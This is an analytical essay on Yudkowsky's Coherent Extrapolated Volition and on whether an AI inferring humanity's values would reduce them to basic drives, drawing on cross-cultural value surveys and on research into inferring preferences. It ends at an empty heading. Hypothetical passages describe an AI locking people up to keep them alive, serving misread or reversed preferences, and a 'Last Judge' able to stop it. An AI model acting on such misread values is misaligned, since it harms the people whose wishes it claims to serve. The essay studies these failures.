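So far, the AI has taken a sum of zero to mean that something is worth nothing, but Yudkowsky's rules treat it differently. Coherence rises as more people actively agree on a wish, and as they hold it with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, although muddled opposition counts for less. So a weak, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might be countered by a strong, clear one among 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted coherence to be easier to counter than to create.

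He gave no formula, but suppose that opposition counts double. Religious law would score 9 − 2 × (5 + 4) = −9, and so would art and wilderness. The drives would keep their scores of 18, 13 and 14, because nobody opposes them. The AI would have no mandate to promote culture, but it would have none to suppress it either. For example, two people would like to restrict art, with strengths of 6 and 3, and the artist opposes them with a strength of 9, so a ban would also score 6 + 3 − 2 × 9 = −9.

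Under these rules, a lack of agreement reduces the AI's *influence*, Yudkowsky's term for how much it does to change the world. The AI does not respond by looking for something more basic that everyone wants. Yudkowsky later explained that "coherent" means the AI should act on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that cohere, not that all of them must. In Arbital's example, if people agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them from the paperclips and leave the toppings alone.

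Suppose the three people have ten plots of land. An AI that maximised the sums in the table would use all ten to grow food, because food scores 18 and wilderness scores 0. An AI that took a score of zero to mean "leave this alone" might feed everyone from three plots and let them decide what to do with the other seven. The first AI reduces people's lives to their basic drives and the second does not, even though both found agreement only on those drives.

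Yudkowsky's rules also limit how the AI may act on the drives themselves. The AI needs more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow kind of future than to rule one out. Preventing famine rules out some terrible futures, so it needs relatively little agreement. Filling every home with babies steers humanity towards a very particular future, so moderate scores of 4, 5 and 4 for children would hardly justify it.

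But if the AI stays out of the dispute over religious law, the side with more soldiers may settle it. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought humanity's volition would probably not converge on a single answer. He asked how an AI that then declined to act would stop others from building a superintelligence by some other method. Inaction might avoid the narrow failure but still leave humanity exposed to the competition Caleiro meant by the wide sense.

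In one passage, Yudkowsky comes closer to the stripping that Caleiro described. If people's volitions did not cohere, he would let the AI try a few other reasonable definitions of what humanity "wants". It could change how far it extrapolated people or the order of the steps. It should look only for coherence, without forcing people's wishes to agree, and should settle for a good enough answer or fail if it found none. But looking only for coherence would not rule out a definition on which people agree about food and children and nothing else. Yudkowsky's safeguard here was a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the outcome and could stop the AI.

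### The rules become optional

Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky demoted the rules about coherence and influence. He had realised that he was using CEV both to describe a pleasant world, which CEV would go on running, and to provide an *initial dynamic*, the first procedure the AI would follow, in which it would ask humanity what should replace that procedure. He now called the rules "auxiliary dynamics", meaning additions that suit the pleasant world. They might still appear in the first procedure, but only if they didn't make it too hard for people to agree on a better one.

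Yudkowsky worried that caution would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. If a strong minority can block any change, people may never agree to abandon a bad procedure. He accepted compromise over ordinary rules, but not over the rules for making rules. If people have to compromise on how to stop compromising, he argued, it becomes almost impossible to stop. He suggested that a side that wins strongly enough might have to be able to rewrite the first procedure entirely.

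This weakens the reply to Caleiro that low coherence leads to inaction, because the rules that would guarantee inaction are now optional. A large group whose members agreed with each other could also do more than before. Yudkowsky considered a case where 80% of people form one coherent group and 20% another, and the 80% vote to exclude the rest. He called this "a real possibility". A majority that cared mostly about comfort and status could in principle rewrite the procedure to serve only those aims.

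The demotion could also help the believer, the artist and the conservationist. They might all vote to replace a procedure that serves only their shared drives with one that lets each community keep its own way of life. Yudkowsky also kept the idea behind the rules, writing that the AI must not force an answer and that humanity might turn out not to want anything in the relevant sense. He later returned to the view that the AI should act only on the coherent parts. An AI that served drives by default would therefore go against his intentions, but the 2004 essay contains no firm rule to prevent it.

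### Half a wish

A commenter on *Troubles with CEV Part1* raised a different problem. Suppose everyone wants people to have superpowers, but they disagree about what to do with the more powerful criminals who would result. If the AI acts only on what they agree about, it will hand out superpowers and do nothing about the criminals. Some people may have wanted the powers only if someone dealt with the criminals, so they would get an outcome they never wanted.

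The same could be true of the children in the table. The believer gives children a 4 because he imagines raising them in his faith. The artist imagines them free to paint whatever they like, and the conservationist imagines them running around in a forest. If the AI asked about children who would grow up with no faith, no art and no forest, the three might answer −3, 1 and −2. The sum would be −4 instead of 13, so having children would no longer pass the filter.

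*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives a reason to expect this to be common. It holds that people have their own culture's "thick and particularistic morality" rather than a hidden goal that all humanity shares. On this view, the believer has a single wish, to raise a child in his religion, and the AI cannot remove the religion and assume that he still wants the rest.

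One solution is to ask people about whole futures. If we add up their original scores, a future with only food, safety, children and status is worth 15 to each of the three. If each community also gets its own law, art or wilderness, the totals rise to 20 for the believer, 22 for the artist and 23 for the conservationist, so all three prefer this future to the one with only the drives. Adding scores is crude, as the superpowers show, but the example suggests that people could disagree about every cultural value and still agree that they don't want a world without any.

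Yudkowsky's "slices" of possible futures seem to fit this approach, but he did not explain how the AI should divide up those futures. If each slice is too detailed, no two people will want the same one. If it is too broad, the AI may find agreement about "children" among people who want very different childhoods for them.

### Hundreds of drives

Even if the filter left only drives, Caleiro's three, "Eat Survive Reproduce", would be a very short list. Yudkowsky objected that an AI given ten principles would ignore every drive those principles left out, and this objection applies even more strongly to a list of three. He numbered the drives up to 245, but only as an illustration, and he acknowledged that human psychology does not really run on such a formula.

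An AI that kept only Caleiro's three values would ignore the other 242. It might lock people up to keep them alive, because its goals would not include their wish for liberty.

But the number of drives also makes Caleiro's outcome less likely. If people have hundreds of drives and share most of them, agreement about drives would preserve much more than eating, surviving and reproducing. Yudkowsky's list of what he valued in humanity includes laughter, fairness, sympathy and mischief. The table included none of these, so they could not appear in the result. If the believer, the artist and the conservationist gave laughter 6, 7 and 6, its total of 19 would put it ahead of food.

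Yudkowsky also had a reason to expect kindness to survive the comparison. People on opposite sides of a conflict hate each other, so their hatreds tend to cancel out. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes add up, like the light waves in a laser. This works only if enough people have some goodwill towards everyone, which evidence on what people share across cultures can help assess.

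People can also share a drive but disagree about what would satisfy it. Everyone may want fairness while disagreeing about what is fair. The three people may all love to laugh, yet score the artist's jokes about priests at −8, 9 and −1. These scores sum to 0, so the AI would have a mandate to provide laughter but not those jokes.

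## What people across cultures do share

Caleiro guessed that he, Yudkowsky and al-Qaeda terrorists have little in common beyond what comes from the older parts of the brain. If that is true of people in general, surveys in different countries should find agreement about comfort, safety and reproduction, and disagreement about nearly everything else. Psychologists have surveyed tens of thousands of people on such questions, and the answers mostly do not fit this pattern.

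### Values that countries rank alike

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, asked people to rate single values, such as honesty, wealth and social justice, as guiding principles in their own lives. The scale ran from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). They sorted 45 of these values into ten types and averaged the ratings within each type. Their best samples, from 13 countries, were representative or close to it, though some covered only one city or group, such as factory workers in Shanghai. They then checked the results against ratings from about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and 19,000 students in 54.

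The table gives results for the 13 countries. The last column is the standard deviation of the countries' averages, so a small number means the countries gave similar ratings.

| Type of value | Examples | Average | Spread between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Being helpful, honest and loyal to people one knows | 4.72 | 0.27 |
| Self-direction | Freedom, creativity, choosing one's own goals | 4.42 | 0.27 |
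| Universalism | Social justice, equality, a world at peace | 4.42 | 0.18 |
| Security | Safety of family and nation, social order | 4.38 | 0.42 |
| Conformity | Politeness, obedience, self-discipline | 4.19 | 0.47 |
| Achievement | Success, ambition, influence | 3.85 | 0.39 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure, enjoying life | 3.73 | 0.52 |
| Stimulation | Daring, variety, excitement | 3.08 | 0.39 |
| Tradition | Devoutness, humility, respect for custom | 2.85 | 0.55 |
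| Power | Authority, wealth, public image | 2.35 | 0.41 |

Teachers and students also ranked benevolence first and power last. To measure how similar the countries were, Schwartz and Bardi correlated each country's ten ratings with the average of the other countries, where a correlation of 1 would mean exactly the same pattern. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the 13 countries, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students.

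Going by the last column of the table, an AI that peeled Caleiro's onion by removing the values on which these countries differ most would remove tradition and hedonism first and keep universalism longest. Among teachers and students, hedonism varies more than any other type, while universalism remains one of the three that vary least. Caleiro's argument would lead us to expect the reverse, since pleasure is about the closest thing on this list to an appetite.

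The result also gives some support to Yudkowsky's hope that kindness would add up across people while hatreds cancelled out. Kindness would only add up this way if people had goodwill towards strangers, which is part of universalism but not of benevolence. Two soldiers on opposite sides can both put loyalty first while being loyal to different armies. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that concern for outsiders matters most to a group when its members have to deal with them, and that it might threaten the group's solidarity during a conflict. Universalism also ranks lower in some places than in others. American students ranked it seventh, below achievement and hedonism.

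A larger exception comes from Africa. Black African students and teachers rated conformity above everything else and gave self-direction unusually little weight, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. The correlation for Ugandan students was only 0.57. Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest that this is because many of the African respondents grew up in households of more than ten people, where living together takes a lot of rules and children have little privacy. Some of these samples also gave less reliable answers, perhaps because rating abstract words on a numerical scale is an odd task. But even taken at face value, the exception doesn't help Caleiro's argument much, because politeness and honouring one's parents are no closer to "Eat Survive Reproduce" than honesty is.

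A more serious problem is that the study compares sample averages, whereas CEV needs agreement between individuals. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the people rate tradition at 6 and half rate it at 0. Both countries average 3, so they agree perfectly by this measure, even though half the people in each country disagree with the other half. The believer who wants religious law and the artist who wants no restrictions could be neighbours in either country. A high correlation between countries therefore shows that no country is very unusual, but it shows much less about whether any two people would accept the same future.

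The labels are also broad, since everyone who rates "family security" highly is thinking of their own family. So the study undermines the claim that people share only drives, but it does not show that what they share is specific enough for an AI to act on.

### Family before mating

Schwartz and Bardi asked about principles, and their list has no separate entry for hunger, sex or having children. Another questionnaire, the Fundamental Social Motives Inventory, starts from the drives themselves. It covers problems that human ancestors faced repeatedly, such as avoiding violence and disease, finding and keeping a partner, gaining status, and looking after relatives. People rate their agreement with statements like "Caring for family members is important to me" from 1 to 7.

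In *Family Matters*, Ko, Pick and colleagues (2020) asked 3,214 adults to rank ten goals. Keeping a partner and caring for family ranked highest, and finding a new partner was overwhelmingly the least important. This surprised the researchers, because evolutionary psychologists, themselves included, had written much more about sexual attraction than about families. But the participants were 47 on average and interested in life coaching, and most were women who had a partner or children, so they had little reason to look for someone new.

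The researchers studied 7,296 people in 27 countries, whose average age was 24. In every country, people cared more about family than about finding a mate. The difference was 1.62 standard deviations, after a correction published in 2021 for coding errors in the Spanish data. Men were keener than women to find a mate, but only by 0.24 standard deviations. Single people cared more about finding a partner than other people did, but they still put family ahead of it by about one standard deviation.

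*Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) extended the survey to 15,915 people. The second wave took place between April and November 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The averages for eight of the eleven scales follow.

| Motive | 2016–2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a partner | 5.69 | 5.73 |
| Caring for family | 5.66 | 5.70 |
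| Caring for one's children | 5.37 | 5.76 |
| Belonging to a group | 4.98 | 5.05 |
| Status | 4.60 | 4.56 |
| Protection from violence | 4.59 | 4.79 |
| Avoiding disease | 4.02 | 4.61 |
| Finding a mate | 3.41 | 3.23 |

Only people with partners answered the questions about keeping one, and only parents answered those about their children. In the earlier wave, care for family scored above status in all 32 countries. Status scored above finding a mate everywhere except Japan, where the two were nearly equal.

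The pandemic works as a rough test of the "Survive" in Caleiro's list. Concern about disease rose more than any other motive in the table but remained well below concern for family. Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022) report in *Family still matters* that the earlier ranking held up. The test was mild, because most respondents were young and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to the old. The two waves also covered partly different countries, so the changes between them are not due to the pandemic alone.

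All of these were convenience samples, mostly students, volunteers and people paid to answer surveys online, so they provide little evidence about groups such as farmers in their sixties. But the gap between family and mating is so large and consistent that it is hard to explain by sampling alone, and most of the obvious biases would make it smaller. Young students are probably more interested in finding a partner than the rest of the population, and less occupied with caring for relatives.

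Unlike the results on values, these results support Caleiro on one point, since people around the world do share motives that natural selection probably built. But the strongest motives concern particular people, such as a partner, a child or a sister, and the wish for sex with someone new ranks last. An AI that kept only these motives would still have to care whether people's partners and relatives were well.

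### How basic is the wish for status?

Status is a harder case because the results of the two questionnaires seem to conflict. Schwartz and Bardi include social status and prestige in their definition of power, which ranks last of their ten types. In the motives survey, status ranked fifth of eleven before the pandemic, with an average above the middle of the scale. That average varied considerably between countries, from 3.76 in Spain to 5.81 in Senegal.

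One explanation is that the questionnaires measure different things. The motives survey includes the statement "I do things to ensure that I don't lose the status I have", which someone can admit to without being proud of it. In the values survey, people say whether authority and wealth are principles to live by. A man might check every day how many people have praised his work and still think praise is a poor thing to build a life around. He would then have a strong drive for status and a second-order desire to be less governed by it. The gap between the survey results is roughly what we would expect if many people were like him.

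People also seem to accept the wish for status more readily when it takes a respectable form. In Schwartz and Bardi's ranking of values, achievement, which covers success by social standards and the approval it brings, comes sixth, well above power. In an experiment Ko and colleagues describe, 565 people said what they would do to pursue different kinds of well-being, and then which motives those activities reflected. When they thought about pleasure, finding a mate mattered about as much as family. Status mattered most when they thought about fully realising their potential, and neither family nor keeping a partner stood out.

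This last finding is awkward for anyone who expects extrapolated values to no longer include status, because these people apparently pictured their best selves as respected. But the respect may have been a by-product of what they wanted to become. Someone who imagines herself as an excellent surgeon will probably also imagine that other surgeons admire her, but she would not necessarily be content with the admiration if she could not operate.

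Status seems to be a common motive that people consider much less important than their families and are reluctant to treat as a principle. This is some evidence that a search for shared drives would find it, but much weaker evidence that people would choose to have an AI promote it.

### What low birth rates show

In many developed countries, women have fewer children on average than the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. People there could raise more children than their great-grandparents could, but they choose to do other things. If reproduction were what people most wanted, those with the most money, the best medical care and the freest choice would tend to have the largest families.

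Birth rates measure how many children people have, which may differ from how many they want. The woman on the pill might want two children but have one because she cannot afford a larger flat. A couple might put off having children until it is too late. If an AI removed these obstacles, births might go up without the AI having imposed a biological goal on anyone. Low birth rates still show that most people do not put reproduction ahead of everything else. Someone who did would give up the larger flat, and probably the career as well, before giving up the second child.

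People who have few children can also care a great deal about family. Ko and colleagues point out that resources are limited, so each additional child leaves less for the others. A couple who stop at one child and spend their evenings helping her with homework may be acting on the drive to care for kin, even though they leave fewer descendants than they could. South Korea has one of the lowest birth rates in the world, yet before the pandemic its respondents scored 5.50 on caring for family, close to the overall average of 5.66.

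### Population growth as evolutionary success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell argues that contraception doesn't show that evolution failed to make humans spread their genes, because enough people have children anyway. He judges evolution's success by how well a species has spread its genes, and scores humans above 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. He also argues that if intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, we should expect to find ruins left by earlier intelligent species that died out, and as far as he knows there are none.

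Cannell also thinks some people aim at something like genetic success. He mentions nobles who cared about bloodlines, and the command to be fruitful and multiply. He expects that if the other motives that lead people to have children failed too often, the genes of people with this aim would become more common.

One commenter objected that Cannell was wrong to measure evolutionary success by total numbers. Natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and such genes can reduce the total. The commenter's example was a gene that helps its carriers slightly while harming the whole species. Suppose 100 animals reproduce without mating, and half of them carry the gene. Because the gene harms everyone, carriers leave only 0.9 offspring each and the others leave 0.8. The next generation has 45 carriers and 40 others, so the population has shrunk to 85 while the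 gene's share has risen from 50% to about 53%. Once every animal carries the gene, the harm is greater and each leaves only 0.7 offspring, so the species heads for extinction.

Cannell replied that selection also acts on groups and species, so a gene that destroys its species eventually destroys itself. The commenter answered that nearly all selection happens between genes within a species. The commenter seems to be right about how selection usually works, although Cannell is right that an extinct lineage can't keep evolving. By the relative measure, people who choose to have one child when they could raise four are doing badly, however many humans there are.

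Another commenter defended Cannell, arguing that world fertility is about 2.3 children per woman, so the species is still replacing itself, and that groups with more children will replace those with fewer. He suggested measuring a species' success by its total body mass. By that standard humans do extremely well, and among mammals only cattle do better, because we breed them for food.

The cattle example is a good reason not to draw conclusions about human values from this debate. If cattle are one of evolution's great successes because there are so many of them, then a species can succeed in evolutionary terms while living in conditions that none of its members would choose.

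Cannell accepts that evolution did not make humans explicitly aim at spreading their genes, and thinks that such a design would probably have failed. He mentions that he is about to have a child, for reasons he can't yet fully explain. An extrapolation would begin with those reasons, and we can't infer them from the fact that there are eight billion people.

### What people say, and what they would say later

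All the survey evidence depends on people reporting their own motives. Someone who says that she values honesty and helps her family sounds like a good friend, so her answer may be a way of gaining status. Schwartz and Bardi address this worry by citing studies in Finland and Israel, which found that people who generally present themselves in a flattering light did not rate the values as more important than others did. They also list many behaviours that the ratings help to predict, including voting, cooperation, delinquency and choice of career.

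These checks are useful, but they cannot fully support the ranking. Suppose everybody overstates benevolence by one point. The people who rate it highest would still be the most helpful, so the ratings would predict behaviour as well as before. But the true average would be 3.72 instead of 4.72, and benevolence would fall from first place to seventh, just behind hedonism. The bottom of the ranking is more secure, because benevolence leads power by 2.37 points. People would have to overstate benevolence and understate power by more than that in total for power to rank higher.

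Ko and colleagues likewise say that they cannot rule out flattering answers, but the respondents were anonymous, and single people were willing to say that they wanted a partner. The team also distinguishes between what preoccupies people and why. A man can report that he spends hours worrying about his status, even if he has no idea that the worry might have helped his ancestors to find mates. A questionnaire can show that people care about their families, but it seems reasonable not to expect it to reveal any hidden motives. The researchers recommend that future studies use behaviour or less direct measures.

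Even completely honest answers would describe people as they are today, whereas CEV concerns what they would want after learning more and growing up further together. A little evidence suggests that the ranking does not depend on ignorance. Teachers and students have had more schooling than most people, yet their average ratings correlated with those of the 13 general samples at 0.98 and 0.97. If education quickly broke down agreement about values, these correlations should have been lower. But the extra schooling is only a very small step towards the learning and growth Yudkowsky had in mind.

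Schwartz and Bardi's explanation for the ranking is a reason for caution. They think people everywhere value honesty and loyalty because groups cannot function without them, so parents and teachers instil them early. If large households lead people to value conformity, people raised in different conditions would value other things. A powerful AI would change those conditions more than any school does. People who no longer needed one another's help might care less about loyalty, or they might care more about it once it required no sacrifice, and we cannot find out which by surveying people who do need one another.

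### How much of Caleiro's premise survives

Caleiro's argument requires that people share little except drives that do not matter to them on reflection. The surveys are evidence against this, at least for people as they are now. This leaves a weaker claim, that much of what people share is probably a product of evolution. But some of the most widely shared motives are also among the most widely endorsed.

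Care for kin is the clearest example. Ko and colleagues report that human children do not produce as much food as they eat until they are between 15 and 22, whereas chimpanzees do so at about five. Children were more likely to survive if they had parents, grandparents and older siblings who wanted to feed them, so selection plausibly favoured that wish. People readily admit to it and rate it near the top of their motives. They also put honesty and helpfulness towards those close to them at the top of their principles.

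Something similar is probably true of fairness, though the evidence is less direct. Pick and colleagues note that our ancestors could not have fed themselves and their children reliably without alliances that shared the risk of a bad day's hunting or gathering. Such alliances tend to fall apart if some members take food but never give any, so selection may well have favoured people who noticed this and minded. Equality and social justice are also part of universalism, the type of value on which the 13 countries differed least.

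Self-direction, which includes freedom and choosing one's own goals, is also near the top of Schwartz and Bardi's list. On average, people rate it about as highly as social justice. This suggests that many people who disagree about religion, art or contraception could still agree that people should live by their own convictions. The agreement would be weaker among the Ugandan students, who put conformity first, and a believer who thinks nobody should be free to choose wrongly might not agree at all.

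## How the choice of what to read in a mind decides the result

An AI that extrapolated someone's wishes could start from what he says he values, as surveys do. It could also start from his behavior, from motives he is unaware of, or from the motives he stands by after thinking about them. For example, a man who buys an expensive watch from a famous brand says he loves fine craftsmanship. Perhaps he really wants other people to notice the watch but doesn't know it. If he found out, he might wish he cared less about being noticed.

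An AI that started from his purchases would get him more famous watches. One that started from the hidden motive would get him admiration, with or without a watch. One that started from what he stands by might introduce him to an obscure watchmaker who does better work. All three could extrapolate without error and still reach very different results.

### A mind with two sets of goals

Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, invented a simple agent to test proposals for extrapolating people's preferences. He described it in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* and said that the economist Robin Hanson's writings had largely inspired it. Hanson has long argued that people often pursue status while sincerely believing they have nobler reasons.

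The agent's unconscious part, the "master", wants health, sex, status and power, but has no direct control over what the agent does. The conscious part, the "slave", has that control, and it wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and whatever else the unconscious part makes it want. For example, the unconscious part might make the agent obsessed with number theory because mathematicians can win status. Years later, when circumstances have changed, the agent suddenly feels, without knowing why, that abstract mathematics is a waste of time, and goes into politics and philanthropy.

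Dai thought this would explain several familiar human behaviors. The agent can honestly say that it loves mathematics for its own sake, because its conscious part knows nothing about the status. It can honestly want power for altruistic reasons, then lose interest in altruism once it has it. It also refuses to be wireheaded without quite knowing why. A wirehead has little chance of sex, status or power, so the unconscious part has given the conscious part an aversion to wireheading.

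Dai then asked whose preferences an AI should extract from this agent. If the AI treats the agent as a single individual, the unconscious part's goals look like the real ones and the mathematics looks like a means to them. The AI would then supply health, sex, status and power, which is very close to what Caleiro feared. Caleiro's argument depended on people disagreeing with one another, but here the AI could reach this result while serving only one person.

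Another answer is to serve only the conscious part. Perhaps only conscious beings matter morally, and the conscious part might win the struggle, since it could build an altruistic AI and switch it on before the unconscious part could delete the altruism. But the conscious part's goals keep changing. An AI that read the agent at thirty would work on number theory, and one that read it at fifty would work on politics. To Dai, this dependence on timing seemed wrong. One commenter asked what was wrong with randomness, since people who love someone usually still love them after reflecting on how much their meeting depended on chance. That seems true, but it doesn't settle whether the AI should read the agent at thirty or at fifty.

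The last answer Dai considered was a compromise between the two parts. He thought this was closest to Hanson's own view, but he wasn't sure he understood the reason for it.

The agent is a toy model, and the same commenter doubted that people contain anything so calculating. He argued that if an unconscious part could switch off pain whenever that would help its plans, torture wouldn't hurt. He also thought mathematics was an implausible choice for a schemer seeking status and sex. Someone else pointed out that Isaac Newton gained a great deal of status, and another reader answered that Newton never had children. The first commenter thought people have a general tendency to become absorbed in whatever their society encourages, because Stone Age people had to learn very different skills in different places. Mathematics would then be a misfiring of that tendency.

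If he is right, the love of mathematics has an evolutionary cause but no hidden goal that the AI could serve instead. This makes the first answer less tempting for many of our interests. It applies less to the watch, because the buyer may well want to be admired at the time of the purchase.

### One purchase, several sets of values

An AI might try to avoid Dai's question by collecting more data. Suppose the man buys a famous watch that scores 6 for craft and 9 for status instead of an obscure one at the same price that scores 9 for craft and 3 for status.

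He may be a rational status seeker who prefers 9 points of status to 3. Or he may care only about craft but mistake each point of status for a point of craft, so that he values the watches at 15 and 12. The AI could test this by offering him two watches of equal status but different craftsmanship. A pure status seeker would have no preference, while a lover of craft would pick the better-made one.

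Even if he picks the better-made one, he could be either a lover of craft with poor judgement or a rational person who values craft and status equally. To the rational person, the first two watches really are worth 15 and 12. As one commenter on Dai's post put it, "One agent's bias is another agent's heuristic." The two men would make the same choice between any two watches, but only the lover of craft would be better off if the AI steered him to the obscure watchmaker.

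Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They split a person into a *reward function*, which scores every action in every situation, and a *planner*, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They assumed that the AI already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would not help. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because we can always define a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the rewards are. For example, the man might hate watches and have a planner that makes him buy them anyway.

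The theorem would still apply if the AI asked him, because his answers are also behavior. The AI would have to decide how far they reflect his values and how far they reflect a wish to sound like a man of taste.

If an AI makes no assumptions about how rational a person is, then for any plan it follows, the person might have a reward function under which that plan does very badly. The loss would be at least half the largest loss that any plan could cause under any reward function.

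### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The planner for the man who hates watches sounds absurd, and the usual way to rule out absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. They found that some of the simplest explanations are useless:

- He wants nothing, and just behaves this way.
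- He wants to do exactly what he does at every moment, and he never makes a mistake.
- He wants the opposite of everything he does, and he always picks the worst option.

Each of these takes little more than a description of his behaviour, which any explanation has to contain in some form. A sensible account must also describe where his biases lie and how strong they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cited an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would need to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

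Choosing the simpler account also doesn't reliably distinguish a sensible account from its exact reverse. In the sensible account, the lover of craft sees the watches as worth 15 and 12 and picks the higher. In the reversed account, he sees them as worth −15 and −12 and picks the lower. He buys the famous watch in both, and the reversed account is barely longer. But an AI that believed the reversed account would try to get him the worst-made watches it could find.

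The claim that a sensible account is more complex than the useless ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann supported mostly with informal arguments. One is that people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people in another experiment changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The point about reversal does not depend on these informal arguments.

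We guess what other people want all the time, and our guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as a mistake, that we did not get from observation alone. For example, most of us think a choice is more likely to be a mistake if the person regrets it. An AI would also need such assumptions to work out what people want.

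Some assumptions would lead to the failure that Caleiro described. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the idea that apparent biases might be rational in our ancestors' environment. An AI that adopted this idea might reason that a weakness for famous names once helped people win allies and mates, so the man wants status and is not making a mistake. If it reasoned this way about enough of his habits, it would treat every departure from his stated values as evidence for an ancestral drive. Armstrong and Mindermann rejected the idea because it assumes that human goals are roughly evolution's goals, "which is certainly not the case".

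The AI might instead be able to examine the man's brain, and Yudkowsky imagined that it might have a complete readout. This would probably rule out the least plausible explanations, since nobody's brain is likely to contain a mechanism that searches for the worst option. But Dai specified exactly how his agent works, including which part controls which, and still had three answers to choose from. A brain scan could show that status drives the man's purchases without his knowing it, but not whether status is one of his values or one of his biases.

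### What later work has added

Researchers on *inverse reinforcement learning*, the technique of inferring rewards from behaviour, have since studied how much ambiguity is left under particular assumptions. Some remains even if the AI knows exactly how a person turns values into choices, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. Let Φ give any number we like to each situation *s*. If a reward function *r* fits someone's behaviour, then so does

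*r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − β E[Φ(*s*′)],

where *a* is the action, *s*′ is the situation that follows, E is the average over what might follow, and β is how much the person discounts the future.

Suppose Φ is 10 inside a jeweller's shop and 0 everywhere else, and the man does not discount the future. The new reward function subtracts 10 when he walks in and adds 10 when he leaves. These cancel, so it predicts the same behaviour as the old one. But if an AI using the new function found a way to put him in the shop without his walking in, it would wrongly count this as a gain of 10 for him.

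A wrong assumption about how people decide can also go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a standard model, in which people choose better options more often but not always, can fit any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen. The method then picks one reward function, which may not be the person's own if they decide in some other way. The AI could therefore fit the man's behaviour well and still misunderstand him.

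*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that its analysis stays largely the same when we add what we already know about someone's likely values. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to an agent's beliefs about how the world works, which behaviour may not settle either. The man might simply believe that famous makers do better work. He would then be like Fred, who asked for the wrong box because he was mistaken about where the diamond was.

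### Feeds that learn from what people do

Social media companies already have to decide what to read in a person. Their algorithms usually rank posts by predicted engagement, such as how likely someone is to reply to a post, share it, or spend a long time on it. This treats behaviour as evidence of what people want.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away, though refilling it would have been fine if it had held salad.

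In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, which happens with probability *p*, she moves on to the next post automatically. Otherwise, the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. A post is worth *v* to the thoughtful self while her interest lasts, and her interest survives each post with probability *q*. Her time is worth *W* per post elsewhere. On average, the number of posts she sees is

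1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and the visit is worth

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first term in each formula covers the time when she is still interested, and the second covers the time when she has had enough but can't stop. Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, and the platform tries two changes to its feed.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Posts per visit | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
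| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

Both changes double her time on the platform, so the platform can't tell from that time which change doubles what she gets out of a visit and which leaves her with nothing. If the platform made the last feed any harder to put down, the thoughtful self would expect to lose by visiting and would stay away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* can change, the feed that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit.

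Impulses are not always bad for people in this model. If posts become more enjoyable as they become harder to put down, engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point. The platform in the model tries only to make users happy, and it fails because it assumes that what they do is what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid that mistake by deciding from the start that the thoughtful self's preferences are the real ones. This is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind, and a platform could not have learned it from the length of people's visits.

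In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared people's behaviour on Twitter (now X) with their own judgements. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

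The tweets the algorithm chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the latest tweets, and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. So people's behaviour was a passable guide to what they said they wanted in general, but a worse guide when the content provoked them.

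A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggests one reason. It found that the feed amplified content that conflicted with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. These users may reply to posts because they reject them, and the algorithm may learn from the replies to show them more such posts. The study did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, the algorithm treats what people oppose as what they want, which is a small version of the reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

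### Asking instead of watching

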